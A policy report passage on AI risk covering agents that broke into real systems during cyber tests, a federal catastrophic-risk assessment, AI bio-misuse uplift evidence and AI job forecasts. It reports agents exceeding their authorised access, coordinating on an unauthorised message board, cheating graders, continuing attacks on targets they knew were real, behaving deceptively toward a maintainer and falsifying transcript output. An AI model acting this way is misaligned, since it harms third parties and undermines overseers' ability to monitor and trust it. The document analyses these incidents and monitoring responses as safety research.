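METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, sent three people to examine the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board by July 13. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some refused, and a few tried to stop the others from transferring private data.

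The volume left little room for human review. Over five days, 70,000 items is about one every six seconds. A person reading one a minute, eight hours a day, would need 146 working days to read them all.

The agents were trying to pass their test. Within hours they had found a way to get correct answers by cheating, but they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained that way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack could not have raised their scores, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained. Ninety-three percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.

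OpenAI had several chances to intervene. Agents began leaving one another messages on May 12. Late that month, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the responders advised that stopping it was not required. After the agents' activity caused an outage on July 4, OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on July 7, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

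Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, eight days after the break-in began, and the company connected the two events on July 20. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this history as a failure both to notice the signs and to act on them.

The evidence is unusually detailed for a corporate accident, but outsiders could check only part of it. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, although they accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for their experiments. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded its safeguards, its response and the full extent of the damage, and it could redact non-public information. The investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. The account of the missed warnings comes only from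 OpenAI, but it is credible because the company had a strong incentive to omit it.

### Three more companies and a government test

After OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that six of those runs led to unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the organizations by July 30, and neither had noticed the access.

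In each case, Claude's task was to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had left access on. The models behaved quite differently when they found signs that their targets were real.

| Model | Runs | Consequence | Response to signs that the target was real |
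|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data | Recognized that the system was real and continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's infrastructure | Suspected the truth early on, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation |
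| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had its own incident from July 25 to 28. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, and the institute counted 19 such actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards against cyber misuse disabled, took the other two. Staff contained the incident about an hour after discovering it.

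The institute had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they did not escape. One tried to get its code into a real software project, but the maintainer rejected it. Scientific American reported that the institute considered this its clearest example yet of an agent showing sustained and potentially deceptive behavior toward a real person without specific instructions to do so. All the attempts failed, and the institute knew of no real-world harm, according to its technical report, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026).

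These failure rates are not comparable. Anthropic's is one run in about 23,500 and the institute's is one in 12, but the institute's agents were supposed to be online, and it counted failed attempts as well as successful break-ins. The count of 17 to two also does not prove that Mythos 5 is more prone to this behavior than GPT-5.6 Sol, since that depends on how many runs each model had.

An average federal rule takes four years, but the unintended consequences GAO warned about caused harm within seven months of its report, counting to Anthropic's first incidents in April, or ten months, counting to the Hugging Face breach.

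### Ordinary security failures or a growing trend?

Anthropic argues that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model pursues the wrong goals. Claude used basic techniques against poorly protected systems, and checking the internet connection before the tests would have prevented all three incidents. Anthropic also admits that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were not ideal, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

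IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) interprets the larger case similarly, and much of the evidence supports that interpretation. If responders had stopped the test on June 27, the break-in two weeks later would probably not have happened. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test when run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software.

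Both of OpenAI's estimates warrant some caution. The company improved its monitoring after the breach specifically to recognize the kinds of behavior involved, so the system's success on the same events is weaker evidence of how it would perform in the next incident. A hundredfold increase in the number of runs would cancel out the estimated hundredfold reduction.

Ordinary security repairs were also not enough, because the agents could find flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI found the compromise in early July, closed the routes it knew about and rebuilt the affected system, as a competent security team normally would. The agents found another route within about a day of the restart. Shutting down the test would have worked, but staff did not yet understand the activity well enough to see why they should.

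The behavior started outside hacking tests. On May 8 an agent assigned to fill in a spreadsheet could not open the linked files and tried to compromise an internal system to reach them. The first message on May 12 came from an agent that lacked a protein database file. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the experimental model and found that complex cheating and unauthorized communication both became more common as training went on, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating.

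AI models are quickly getting better at such attacks. The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided, measured by the time a human expert needs, was doubling about every eight months, or almost tripling each year. By May 2026 the institute had found that newer models were ahead of that trend. As with METR's time horizon, models that can complete test tasks twice as long won't necessarily cause twice as much damage in the real world.

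A more skilled model is not necessarily more likely to misuse its skill. OpenAI describes its experimental model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, yet Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, estimates that Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity. Unless OpenAI ran far fewer Sol agents, differences in training probably mattered a great deal. The newest of Anthropic's three models was the only one that stopped, although Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

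The two readings are compatible. Poor security let the agents reach real companies, and their growing capability made the consequences serious. A chatbot from 2023 with the same accidental internet access would probably have done nothing worth reporting. If capability keeps rising, a company with unchanged security will have more serious accidents and less time to stop them. Security and training can still offset this trend, but they have to improve at least as fast as capability does.

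These cases provide little evidence about how agents behave in ordinary use. Every break-in happened in a test where the model's task was to attack something and at least some normal protections were missing. After Anthropic's announcement, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. The UK institute's incident brings the number of organizations to three.

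### GAO's questions after the incidents

The incidents showed that testing a model before use can itself cause harm, so tests need containment as strong as that used anywhere else the model runs. They also showed that small tests can miss rare behavior. If every run carried the risk Anthropic observed, one in about 23,500, a test of 1,000 runs would have a 96 percent chance of missing the behavior, and a test of 10,000 runs would still have about a 65 percent chance of missing it.

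Evaluators should include situations that seem to provoke trouble, such as impossible tasks and contact between agents, instead of only repeating the same tests more times. Nobody has settled how reliable an agent must be before release or who should decide. Cutting off internet access makes a test safer, but the test may then not reveal how an agent behaves online.

The main lesson about monitoring is that detecting a problem is not enough unless someone is required to respond. OpenAI has now told staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and testing that involves both tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

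That monitoring depends on accurate records. METR found that agents had falsified some of the recorded output in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. All the cases were small, but they are a reason to keep records where agents cannot alter them.

Oversight from outside the companies is much less settled. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behavior and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR's own investigation at OpenAI covered neither the training history nor the remedies. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. CRS's question about compulsory testing by CAISI also remains open, as does which incidents companies should have to report to the government.

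The incidents provide no useful evidence on GAO's third question, about the workforce. An agent that can break into a server may still be bad at most office jobs, and none of the investigations measured effects on employment.

GAO did not consider who should pay when an agent harms a third party. In the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic wrote the instructions and Irregular supplied the environment, and neither noticed the open connection. The security company that lost its credentials had no part in the test. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is sensible for an engineering review, but it does not settle who is legally liable.

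## The legally required assessment of catastrophic risk

Companies lost data and credentials in the AI break-ins of 2026, but nobody died. Congress had ordered an assessment of far larger disasters in December 2022 by passing the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defense bill. The Act refers to "emerging technologies" and does not mention AI by name.

### What Congress ordered

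The Act is now part of Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's better-known definition of existential risk also includes outcomes that permanently and drastically limit humanity's potential. If people survived but could never regain control from AI, the outcome would be existential under Bostrom's definition but only catastrophic under the Act's.

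The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must coordinate the assessment with more than a dozen departments, agencies and White House offices. The first report to Congress was due on December 23, 2023, and another is due every ten years. Each report must give expert estimates of the total catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. It must also give these estimates for each of the most worrying threats where this is "reasonably feasible and credible". Finally, it must forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten years.

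Ten years between reports is a long time for AI. The second report is due in December 2033, and in July 2026 Metaculus forecasters predicted that the first general AI system would arrive more than a year before then.

The department must also add an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan, which sets out how agencies work together in a disaster. The annex must contain a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe. Under the U.S. Code, planners must assume that much critical infrastructure is down, that state and local governments can barely function, and that the military cannot help much. FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of adding the annex, and the department must report to Congress within a year of the exercise.

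Congress set no deadline for the annex, so the later deadlines start only once the department has written it. The only new power the Act gives the department is to coordinate the work. The original Senate bill, the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, would have created an interagency committee on these risks, but the final law left it out.

### How RAND judged six hazards

Homeland Security and FEMA assigned the assessment to a research center that RAND runs for the department. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews unclassified research on six hazards, without an expert survey or a new model. RAND presented the report as new in a newsletter item of October 31, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), about ten months after the statutory deadline.

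The team judged severity in four categories: deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and loss of human capabilities, such as health or control over one's surroundings. So a disaster that killed relatively few people could still count as catastrophic if it stopped governments from functioning. The statements about likelihood are much less uniform.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
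|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 3,000 meters wide | Once in about 10 million years | Geologic record and astronomical observations |
| Supervolcano eruption | 0.0067 percent a year | Clear record of past eruptions, with gaps |
| Warming above 4°C | Less than 1 percent | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades |
| Nuclear war | Negligible to more than 80 percent this century | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones |
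| Severe pandemic | No single figure, but natural pandemics will increase | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for engineered ones |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modeling |

The annual figure for supervolcanoes implies a 0.2 percent chance of an eruption over the Act's 30-year period. The chance of a large asteroid impact over the same period is about 0.0003 percent.

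Willis and colleagues focus on how each disaster might unfold and where people could interrupt it, rather than on its probability. They give two reasons. Evidence is sparse for many of the hazards, and they would have little confidence in a probability from any source, including structured surveys of experts. They also think ranking the hazards by probability would hide more than it revealed, because an asteroid's orbit and a decision to start a war are such different processes.

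That is a defensible way to help planners, but it does not meet one of the Act's requirements. Congress made an exception for estimates of individual threats that are infeasible, but not for the estimate of total risk over 30 years. The RAND team did not include that estimate in its list of the tasks it took on. Readers learn that overall risk has been rising and will probably keep rising, but not how high it is.

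The team is careful to separate confidence from probability. Low confidence in a prediction of collapse means that the prediction could easily change with new knowledge, not that collapse is unlikely. Its term "deep uncertainty" covers situations in which analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how probable the outcomes are or how to value them. (Its use of two other terms may confuse specialists. It calls uncertainty that research can reduce "aleatory" and uncertainty about the unknowable "epistemic", which is roughly the reverse of normal usage.)

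### AI as an amplifier and as a hazard

Willis and colleagues treat AI mainly as an amplifier of other dangers, because software has no physical force of its own. Malicious people may use it to plan an attack, or an AI system may fail in an important role because its goal was badly specified or its surroundings differ from its training. They think a machine is unlikely to launch nuclear weapons by itself, and worry more that a faulty system could give a leader a false warning of incoming missiles. A government might also attack first because it overestimates AI's ability to find all of an enemy's weapons.

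AI could also reduce some risks, for instance by helping to detect pandemics and asteroids. The team therefore wants decision-makers to consider net risk, which is the risk that remains after accounting for AI's benefits and the effect of any safeguards.

The assessment is weaker on AI as a hazard in its own right. It considers the likelihood of an AI takeover over 100 years unknowable, and finds "no compelling evidence" that one could occur in the next 30. It also finds inadequate evidence that AI's effects on other hazards would produce a global catastrophe in that time. A lack of evidence that these outcomes could happen is compatible with deep uncertainty, unlike evidence that they could not.

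The team cites two works for its 30-year judgment on takeover, an article about AI consciousness and a paper on whether the abilities of language models really jump suddenly as the models grow. Neither topic settles the matter, because an AI system would not need to be conscious to escape control, and an ability that grows smoothly can still become dangerous.

The researchers report several surveys but treat them as opinion. In a 2022 survey of 559 AI researchers, the median estimate was a 5 percent chance that advanced AI's long-run effect would be "extremely bad", such as human extinction. In a separate study, 80 participants, 32 of them with AI expertise, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5 percent. That is about 25 times the 30-year chance of a supervolcano eruption, so leaving out such estimates changes the comparison substantially.

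The team's table of possible measures lists response and recovery after an AI catastrophe as "not applicable", because nobody knows what form the catastrophe would take. This fits poorly with the rest of the assessment, because if AI mainly makes pandemics and wars more likely, then vaccines, food stocks and backup communications are also preparations for AI disasters.

### Whether the strategy and exercise followed

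In October 2024, Willis and colleagues described their work as the foundation for the Act's other requirements. The strategy and the exercise were still to come at that point. It is unclear whether the department has since written the annex. Without it, FEMA has no legal deadline for the exercise.

In September 2025, about 80 officials, researchers and industry representatives met in the Capitol to discuss artificial general intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), which summarizes the meeting, concludes that the government had yet to develop robust contingency plans for future AI systems that create systemic risks. FEMA may have made more progress on the general problem of feeding and sheltering people without power or transport.

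### Evidence on biological misuse

Researchers have come closer to measuring AI's effect on biological misuse than on any other catastrophic risk. They try to measure uplift, or how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something compared with other tools.

President Biden's 2023 AI order led to two federal studies of the subject. Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction completed the first, on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, in April 2024. The office concluded that advances in AI could lower the barriers for attackers at every skill level, and that gaps in existing rules on biological and chemical safety would make the problem worse. The department consulted experts inside and outside government but did not estimate how much more likely an attack would become.

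The order also required the Defense Department to commission a study from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The March 2025 report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, examined specialized biological design tools as well as chatbots. It found that AI could help design individual molecules, but that no available tool could design a new virus from scratch, partly because suitable training data did not exist. People would still have to make and test any design in a laboratory. The committee recommended that agencies watch for new data and abilities that would change this assessment.

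Part of the finding was soon out of date. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported working viruses whose genomes an AI model had generated. These viruses infect only bacteria and closely resemble a known virus, so they are not evidence that a tool could design a human pathogen, but they do show why the committee wanted continuous monitoring.

Neither study measured how untrained people with a chatbot perform in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues did so in a randomized trial in the summer of 2025. They assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks relevant to biological risk, using either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The main endpoint was completing the whole set of core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 percent) did so, compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6 percent).

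The difference was not statistically significant, and with only nine successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. A rough calculation from those counts gives a 95 percent interval of 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the groups' success rates, so AI could have cut the success rate by four-fifths or almost tripled it.

The researchers later pooled the individual tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That interval is consistent with AI lowering the chance of success, having no effect, or helping enough to matter a great deal over a longer project. If three independent steps each become 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole project becomes 2.7 times as likely to succeed. Using the ends of the interval instead, the project becomes 0.4 times or 18 times as likely to succeed.

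Anthropic's evidence concerns newer models and a different question. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it could help more capable groups with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic put its models above CB-1 but below CB-2. It also said Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers with ample resources.

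| Evidence | People and AI systems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security, 2024 | Attackers at every skill level, AI in general | AI could lower barriers, by an unknown amount |
| National Academies, 2025 | Users of biological design tools and chatbots | No tool could design a new virus from scratch |
| Hong and colleagues | Novices with mid-2025 chatbots | No significant difference in completing all core tasks |
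| Anthropic, 2026 | Attackers with 2026 models | Above CB-1, below CB-2 |

These results are compatible, mainly because they concern different people and different models. Novices may fail because they lack practical skill, which a chatbot can only partly replace, but a chatbot can provide specialist knowledge that a trained team may need. The models in the trial were also about a year older than Mythos 5. By early October 2026, nobody had published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

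The standard of proof also differs. Hong and colleagues asked whether the data showed an effect, whereas a developer deciding on safeguards may ask whether it can rule one out. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. The trial by Hong and colleagues would not have settled that question, since its interval for a typical task extends to 2.62. Anthropic's conclusions depend mostly on tests it runs and interprets itself, so outsiders have less reason to trust them than those of a published trial.

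AI's effect on total risk also depends on who is likely to attack. Suppose that 1,000 novices would each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe without AI, and ten expert groups would each have a one-in-a-thousand chance. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.001 from the novices and 0.01 from the groups. Doubling every group's chance would add ten times as much risk as doubling every novice's. These numbers are invented, but they show why even a much larger trial with novices cannot measure the total risk.

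### Whether such events can have a probability

There has never been an AI-assisted pandemic, so any probability for one has to be a person's degree of belief. Such a belief is still meaningful because it implies what the person would give up to prevent the event. People disagree about whether officials should rely on such beliefs when nobody can check them against outcomes.

Willis and colleagues would not give figures, but other researchers have asked experts for them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, which asks experts for their judgments over several rounds. Its 272 participants considered 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of these risks, they saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continued.

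The study gives more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion as examples of catastrophic harm. The dollar threshold is lower than the Act's standard, which is a setback to civilization at the global scale. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion. The participants also specialize in AI risk, according to MIT Sloan, and people who choose that field probably consider the danger greater than their colleagues do.

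The total risk that Congress asked for cannot be calculated from estimates of each risk alone, even perfect ones. If 18 risks each have a 10 percent chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 85 percent if they are independent, but only 10 percent if they all occur together or not at all. The risks overlap a good deal, since the same system could enable cyberattacks and weapons, so the total depends heavily on how the risks are connected, which is even harder to estimate than the individual risks.

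Disagreement about a probability can still be useful because it indicates how much research on the question is worth. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) applies the expected value of perfect information, a standard concept from decision analysis, to catastrophic risks. This value is how much knowing the truth in advance would improve the expected result of a decision.

Take the earlier example of a $10 billion measure that prevents 60 percent of a $500 billion loss, and suppose the government must decide now. One expert puts the probability of the loss at 1 percent and another at 10 percent, and officials think each is equally likely to be right. The average is 5.5 percent, so acting has an expected total cost of $21 billion, against $27.5 billion for doing nothing. But if the first expert is right, the measure costs $7 billion more than it is expected to save. Research that identified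 the right expert in advance would avoid that waste half the time, so it would be worth up to $3.5 billion.

### Why the worst outcomes dominate

Expected loss is probability multiplied by damage, summed over all outcomes. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of an event that kills 10,000 people, a 1 percent chance of one that kills a million, and a 0.1 percent chance of one that kills a billion. The expected deaths are 1,000, 10,000 and 1 million, so the least likely event accounts for 99 percent of the total.

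The result therefore depends almost entirely on the chance of the worst event, which is the number officials know least about. If that chance is 0.01 percent instead of 0.1 percent, expected deaths fall by 89 percent, whereas halving the estimated chance of the mildest event lowers them by only 0.05 percent.

Statisticians often describe losses from disasters with a power law, in which the probability of a loss larger than x is proportional to x^(−α). Each tenfold range of losses contributes 10^(1−α) times as much to the expected loss as the range below it. This contribution shrinks as losses grow if α is 1.5, but if α is 0.5, it grows about 3.2 times with each range, and the total is limited only by how much there is to lose. For a hazard with no past cases, we can't estimate α from data.

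Priorities also depend on values. Some utilitarians consider extinction even worse because they also count the people who would never be born. People who put more weight on justice or on duties to their own community may give priority to those alive today. Willis and colleagues look for measures that both groups could support, without choosing between their views.

This sensitivity is a good reason not to rank hazards by a single expected loss, but it does not justify ignoring the worst outcomes, because a small change in their probability can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

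### What agencies can do without agreed probabilities

Agencies can start with measures that help against several hazards or cost little if the feared event never happens. Participants at the Capitol meeting called these "no-regrets" actions, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The federation's options include independent testing of AI systems, incident reporting by developers, war games, and a government-wide center for AI risk partly modeled on the National Counterterrorism Center. Participants also wanted agencies to watch for signs of increased bioweapons activity, which could give warning whether or not AI was the cause.

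Agencies can also compare measures without first agreeing on how likely a disaster is. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, consulted 24 American experts to identify the most promising ways to make AI catastrophes less likely. Experts may find it harder to estimate the size of a risk than to judge which of two laws would reduce it more. Agencies can also track what attackers can do. Willis later worked on a repeatable method for assessing how the maturity and spread of technology affect malicious biological capabilities, according to RAND's *Henry H. Willis — Publications*.

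Willis and colleagues advise governments to develop plans when "adequate evidence" supports the risk assessments, but they rate the evidence on AI as poor. Agencies that applied this advice strictly could delay planning for AI. Willis and colleagues also advise planners to adapt to uncertainty that research cannot resolve, which is the more useful advice for AI.

Screening DNA orders is one measure that does not require agreement about AI. Laboratories buy custom DNA from specialized companies, which can check whether an order matches a dangerous organism or toxin and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. This can stop an attacker whether the plan came from a chatbot or a textbook. It also addresses the practical stage of the work, where nearly all of the novices in the trial failed. Screening software needs regular updates as biological design tools improve.

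Federal policy on screening has been unsettled since 2025. OSTP, the White House science office, issued a framework in April 2024 under President Biden's AI order. It would have required researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. In July, the administration's AI Action Plan called for mandatory screening at federally funded institutions, but the deadline passed in August without a new version of the framework.

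OSTP had still not published a replacement in early 2026, and no federal law required DNA companies to screen their orders. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that year directing the Commerce Department to write such a requirement. It would apply more broadly than the 2024 framework, which covered only purchases made with federal research money. Many large companies already screen voluntarily, at a cost their competitors can avoid.

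## Federal forecasts of AI's effect on jobs

Job losses have a long statistical record, but federal forecasts of AI's effect on work still vary widely. The White House published the first major forecast, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, in December 2016. Its staff reported two estimates of the share of American jobs that automation threatened over the next decade or two, 9 percent and 47 percent, and did not choose between them. They also thought AI might "not have large, new effects on the economy", as quoted in the International Business Times.

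Because the staff could not predict which industries would suffer most, they wanted policies for the whole economy, including more training, stronger unemployment insurance and wage insurance. They calculated that six times as much money for job training would let another 2.5 million people retrain each year. With about 150 million jobs in the country, retraining 9 percent of workers at that rate would take over five years, and retraining 47 percent would take about 28 years.

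### Why the estimates were 9 and 47 percent

The higher figure comes from a 2013 paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford (Oxford Martin School, 2016). They studied 702 occupations. Machine-learning researchers first judged whether computers could do all the work in 70 of them. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to identify which features made a job hard to automate, such as a need for originality, persuasion or manual dexterity, and to estimate every occupation's probability of automation. They counted everyone in an occupation as at high risk if its probability was above 70 percent.

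Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn produced the lower figure in 2016 for the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development. They started from Frey and Osborne's judgments about what machines could do, but combined them with a survey of individual workers about their tasks. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent probability of automation, but in the survey only about a quarter of these clerks worked without teamwork or face-to-face contact. Arntz and her colleagues therefore estimated a probability for each worker and counted only those above 70 percent.

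Suppose an occupation has 100 workers. Thirty do almost entirely routine work, and their jobs have a 96 percent probability of automation. The other 70 also deal with clients, and their jobs have a 66 percent probability. The average is 75 percent, so a forecast that rates whole occupations counts all 100 workers as high risk, while one that rates each worker's job counts only the 30.

Newer estimates depend just as much on the cutoff. In *U.S. AI Action Plan RFI Response*, Manning (2025) told the White House that today's AI would probably affect roughly 80 percent of the workforce in some way. A 2023 study he co-wrote estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of a similar share of workers, but half or more of the tasks of only about 19 percent.

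All these studies estimate what machines could do, not how many people will lose their jobs. Automating a task may cost more than paying someone to do it, and customers may prefer a person. If AI makes a service cheaper, people may also buy so much more of it that employment rises.

The 2016 report's forecast of who would be affected has proved less accurate than its range. Inside Privacy's *White House Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and the Economy* notes the report's finding that the threatened jobs were concentrated among lower-paid workers. The president's Council of Economic Advisers applied Frey and Osborne's probabilities and found that 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure, compared with 4 percent of those paying more than $40. But language models turned out to be good at writing and programming, so many of the most exposed jobs are now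 in offices.

### The Congressional Budget Office

The Congressional Budget Office published *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy* on December 20, 2024. The House Budget Committee (2024), which had commissioned the report, described its analysis as qualitative. The report explains how AI could change growth, employment, wages and the distribution of income, but does not estimate the effect on the federal budget. The office was uncertain whether AI would raise or lower revenue, and equally uncertain about spending.

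AI could raise or lower federal revenue because it can enlarge the economy while shifting income to people and companies that pay lower tax rates. For example, if the government collects 25 cents of each dollar of wages and 15 cents of each dollar of profit, revenue falls by $10 billion when AI moves $100 billion from wages to profits. At an average rate of 20 cents on the dollar, the economy would have to grow by about $50 billion for the government to break even. Any extra spending on unemployed workers would increase the growth needed.

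In its February 2026 outlook, the Congressional Budget Office assumed that generative AI would add about 0.1 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labor and capital. After ten years, the same workers and machines would produce about 1 percent more. Outside estimates vary widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over a decade, while Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that it could add 1.5 points a year to the growth of output per worker, or about 16 percent over ten years.

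The office's baseline is of little use as a warning of mass unemployment because its long-run projections assume that the unemployment rate returns to a normal level after any shock. That assumption is reasonable for recessions, but it excludes permanent displacement.

In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) worked through several long-term scenarios for the federal debt, with different combinations of faster productivity growth, greater inequality, job displacement and a larger share of income for owners of capital. Elmendorf, who ran the Congressional Budget Office from 2009 to 2015, told The Center Square that he saw no sign of Congress grappling with AI's effect on taxes and spending.

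### Ten-year projections of occupations

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment in each occupation ten years ahead. It first projects the size of the labor force and the economy, then how much each industry will produce and how many workers it will need. Finally, it divides those workers among occupations. AI affects the projections mainly at this last step. If analysts think AI will let an industry manage with fewer customer service representatives, for example, they lower that occupation's share of the industry's jobs.

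In early 2025 the bureau published case studies of how it had done this for 2023 to 2033.

| Occupation | Projected change in employment, 2023–33 |
|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | −5.0 percent |
| Medical transcriptionists | −4.7 percent |
| Claims adjusters | −4.4 percent |
| Credit analysts | −3.9 percent |
| Paralegals | +1.2 percent |
| All occupations | +4.0 percent |
| Software developers | +17.9 percent |

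The steepest decline in the table is about half a percent a year, which an employer could achieve without dismissing anyone, by not replacing some of the people who leave. The bureau expects gradual change because companies have usually adopted new technology slowly. It expects more software developers because businesses will need people to build and maintain AI systems.

The bureau also assumes full employment in the final year of its projections. If AI destroyed millions of jobs, the method would assign the workers who lost them to other occupations. The projections can therefore show which occupations may shrink, but not whether people will find work elsewhere.

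In its next round of projections, in August 2025, the bureau forecast 5.2 million more jobs by 2034. Two months later, the Office of Senator Sanders' *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025) warned that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million jobs within ten years, well over half the national total. Sanders's staff got that figure by asking ChatGPT how much of each occupation machines could do. It is another estimate of technical potential, based on a chatbot's judgments where Frey and Osborne used experts', and it provides no evidence of how quickly employers will automate that work.

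The Council of Economic Advisers estimated in 2024 that about 10 percent of workers were in jobs that were highly exposed to AI and required relatively modest skill, the combination it considered most vulnerable. It found little evidence that AI would reduce overall employment. The council's January 2026 paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, is mainly about growth. It compares AI with the Industrial Revolution and considers whether some countries will pull far ahead of others.

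### What has happened to employment so far

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford have published the most prominent evidence of harm. In their August 2026 update, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed occupations was 19 percent below that of their peers, though the update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement". The gap was 13 percent in the first version, a year earlier.

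The 19 percent gap is a difference between two groups, so it also grows when employment in the comparison group rises. It does not mean that a fifth of these workers lost their jobs. In the data for the first version, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 6 percent since late 2022, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had risen by 6 to 9 percent.

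To isolate AI's effect, the Stanford researchers used payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for millions of workers. They compared workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI at the same firm in the same month. If a firm cut staff because interest rates rose or sales fell, both groups should have suffered, so the comparison removes that effect. But it can't remove a shock that hit exposed occupations across all firms. For example, technology companies hired too many programmers during the pandemic, then cut back at about the time ChatGPT appeared.

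Remote work is another rival explanation. Many AI-exposed jobs are also easy to do from home, and new graduates learn less when experienced colleagues are not in the room. Employers who let staff work remotely may therefore prefer to hire people who need no training. The first version of the study found a similar pattern after leaving out occupations suited to remote work, which counts against this explanation. Remote work spread in 2020, before the gap opened, but that timing doesn't rule it out, because the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022 could have hidden its effect.

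Wu reported in September 2026 that unemployment among graduates had not spiked. An unemployment rate does not isolate AI's effect, because it combines exposed and unexposed occupations and also changes with the economy. It also leaves out people who stopped looking for work or returned to school, and it counts a graduate who waits tables as employed.

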